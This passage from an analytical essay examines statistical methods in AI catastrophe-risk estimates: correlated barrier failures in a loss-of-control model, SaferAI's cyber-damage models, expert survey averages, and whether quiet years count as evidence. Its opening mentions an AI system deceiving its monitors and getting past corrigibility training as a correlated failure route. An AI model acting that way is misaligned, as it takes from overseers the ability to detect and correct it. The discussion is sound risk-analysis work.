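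Dependence among the barriers would also raise the mean. The published estimate assumes that barriers fail independently, which the paper acknowledges may underestimate correlated failures. A system able to deceive its monitors may also be able to get through corrigibility training, which is meant to make it accept correction. At the extreme, whatever defeats the strongest barrier on each path defeats the others too. The chance that all the barriers fail is then the failure probability of the strongest one, which is 40% or 45% on every path, and the total rises to 39%. The true total is presumably between 13% and 39%, a much wider range than the published interval.

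The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, but this score tells us little about how bad things would be after a loss of control. The preprint describes the score as conditional on losing control and concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios. In its formula, however, each consequence's probability already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the score is low mainly because the model makes loss of control unlikely. Without that factor, the severities add up to about 14, more than the scale allows, because the formula adds consequences that can happen together.

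### Models of expected damage

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, builds models that estimate money lost per year. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each factor. The analysts fit a distribution to these numbers and combine the factors by Monte Carlo simulation.

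A most likely value and an interval do not determine which curve to fit, and they can conflict once a curve is chosen. Suppose an expert says a group will most likely make 100 attempts a year, with a 90% range from 20 to 500. A lognormal with that range has a median of 100 but peaks at 38. An analyst who fits a lognormal has to treat the expert's "most likely" value as a median or give up the range.

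Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine security experts estimated how much AI would help attackers, given its scores on two sets of test tasks. They then discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Their estimates varied much more for quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The estimates also varied more as the test tasks became harder, so they were least certain for the most capable systems.

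We can illustrate the possible effect on the mean by assuming that the three quantities are lognormal, each with an error factor of 5, and that the chance of success is known. If the three are independent, their product has an error factor of 16 and a mean 4.2 times its median, and just over half the mean comes from the upper tail. If a single misjudgement about AI's usefulness affects all three equally, the product's error factor is 125 and its mean is 74 times its median.

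*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review from the same organisation, found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies of this kind. It calls for better methods for both dependence and tail risk. One of the tools it discusses is the copula, a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen degree of dependence.

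The SaferAI models avoid one fault of the 2022 essay. The analysts sample all the factors for one expert at a time and then pool the results, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout a trial. But the pooled mean is the arithmetic mean of the experts' means, so the least certain expert can account for most of it, as on the NRC's pipe-break panel.

The analysts also tried large language models in place of human experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, and the total risk was lower too. Their estimates were also less uncertain than the human ones, especially about more capable AI. If the distributions are skewed to the right, this lower uncertainty would reduce the mean even where the models and humans agreed on the median. Switching from human experts to models may therefore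 lower the estimated damage without any new information about attackers.

The methodology's main output is expected yearly damage, which is a mean, but it is also meant to support claims of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in damage". In the illustration above, with a median of $100 million a year, the mean is $420 million if the quantities are independent and $7.4 billion if they move together. The chance of more than $1 billion in damage rises only from 9% to 22%. As with the reactor limit, the chance of exceeding a threshold changes less than the mean but doesn't show how large the worst losses could be.

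Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. For now, they consider comparisons within and between the models more useful than the dollar figures. In seven of the nine scenarios, for example, the AI systems available when they ran the study raised the estimated risk above a baseline without AI. Relying on comparisons seems sensible, since an error common to both sides may cancel out. But a tail on only one side will not cancel, and the experts' wide ranges for capable AI may be such a case.

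Other analysts avoid exact inputs. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) assign likelihoods to bands that span orders of magnitude. Murray, Barrett and colleagues review this method. Bands overstate precision less than exact inputs do, but someone who multiplies the steps still has to choose a value for each band. If three successive steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, their product can lie anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

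### Means and medians in expert surveys

Most of these models depend on judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) attributes early models' need to rely heavily on experts to the lack of historical precedents. Many people skip the model and ask experts directly for the probability of catastrophe. The answers are usually skewed, with many low figures and a few very high ones, so the mean is above the median.

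In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, machine-learning researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. The June 2026 preprint cites the survey for "medians" of 5% to 14%, which seems to mix the median with the mean.

The mean and median alone show that most of the mean comes from the upper half of the answers. Half the respondents answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must have averaged at least 24%. A lognormal with the same mean and median would have an error factor of about 11 and a tail share of 42%. The lognormal is only a rough comparison, because real answers stop at 100% and cluster on round numbers.

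As with the pipe-break panel, the median suits reporting what the field thinks, and the mean suits someone who considers each respondent equally likely to be correct. A reader who gives less credit to the highest answers should use a lower figure, but the reason for doing so should also apply to very low answers.

The choice of respondents can matter more than the choice of average. In 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk. The lowest answer was 1.9%, and every average of the answers to each of his two questions was between 20% and 40%. In the 2022 essay's survey, multiplying the average estimates for each step gave 29.6% for the self-described experts and 18.7% for all respondents. Its author suspected that people who find AI frightening are more likely to become experts in its risks. If so, taking the experts' median does not remove the bias, because the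 bias shifts the whole group.

The estimate also depends on how the question is asked. In the essay's survey, direct estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe averaged 23.2% for all respondents and 39.1% for the experts. Both figures are higher than the products of the same groups' answers for the six steps. Respondents may be including routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out, or they may find it hard to judge each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened.

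### Whether years without a catastrophe count as evidence

For a reactor, accident-free years remove weight from rates well above 1/T. People disagree about whether catastrophe-free years of AI do the same.

The online essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that evidence does not bring people's estimates of AI catastrophe together as it does for a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause an extinction, but each observation of an orbit bears directly on the chance of an impact, so people who start with different opinions end up close together. With AI, the essay argues, a year without catastrophe fits a theory that predicts disaster as well as it fits one that predicts safety. The likelihood ratio between the theories is therefore close to 1, and each side stays close to its prior. The essay claims that even a thousand safe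 years would not settle the matter.

Whether this is right depends on how probable a record without a catastrophe is under the pessimistic theory. The table compares that probability under three views.

| View | 4 quiet years | 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 10% a year | 67% | 14% |
| Constant rate of 0.3% a year | 99% | 94% |
| No risk until AI passes some threshold, which is still ahead | 100% | 100% |

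A constant risk of 0.3% a year corresponds roughly to the preprint's 12.8% by 2070. Years without a disaster soon count against the first view, barely affect the second and cannot affect the third. The essay is right about most pessimists, who hold something like the third view. They expect the danger to come from systems more capable than the present ones, so they never predicted a disaster in the years so far.

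The claim about a thousand years goes too far, however. If a forecaster gives catastrophe a 50% chance of happening within five years of a particular capability, five years without catastrophe after that capability arrives would be evidence against the forecast. Quiet years are useless as evidence only if the forecaster can keep moving the threshold. It would therefore help if forecasters stated which capabilities they think bring the danger and how soon they expect it to follow.

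The essay's second argument is that the same event can push people's estimates in opposite directions. If a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws, one person may raise their estimate because they think capabilities are growing faster than the ability to control them, while another may lower theirs because they expect the warning to prompt governments to act. This does happen, but the two people have also made different predictions about the following years, such as whether regulation will tighten, and these can be checked long before any catastrophe.

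The record is more informative about smaller and more frequent harms. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and the yearly figures show no change, someone can quickly review the model. They also suggest that the absence of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. The bound is loose, because a rate of 0.3 attacks a year still has a 5% chance of producing ten years without one. A ten-year record with no attacks therefore excludes little below one attack every three years. The record also comes from years when people had weaker AI systems or none, and the rate may be different once they have better ones.
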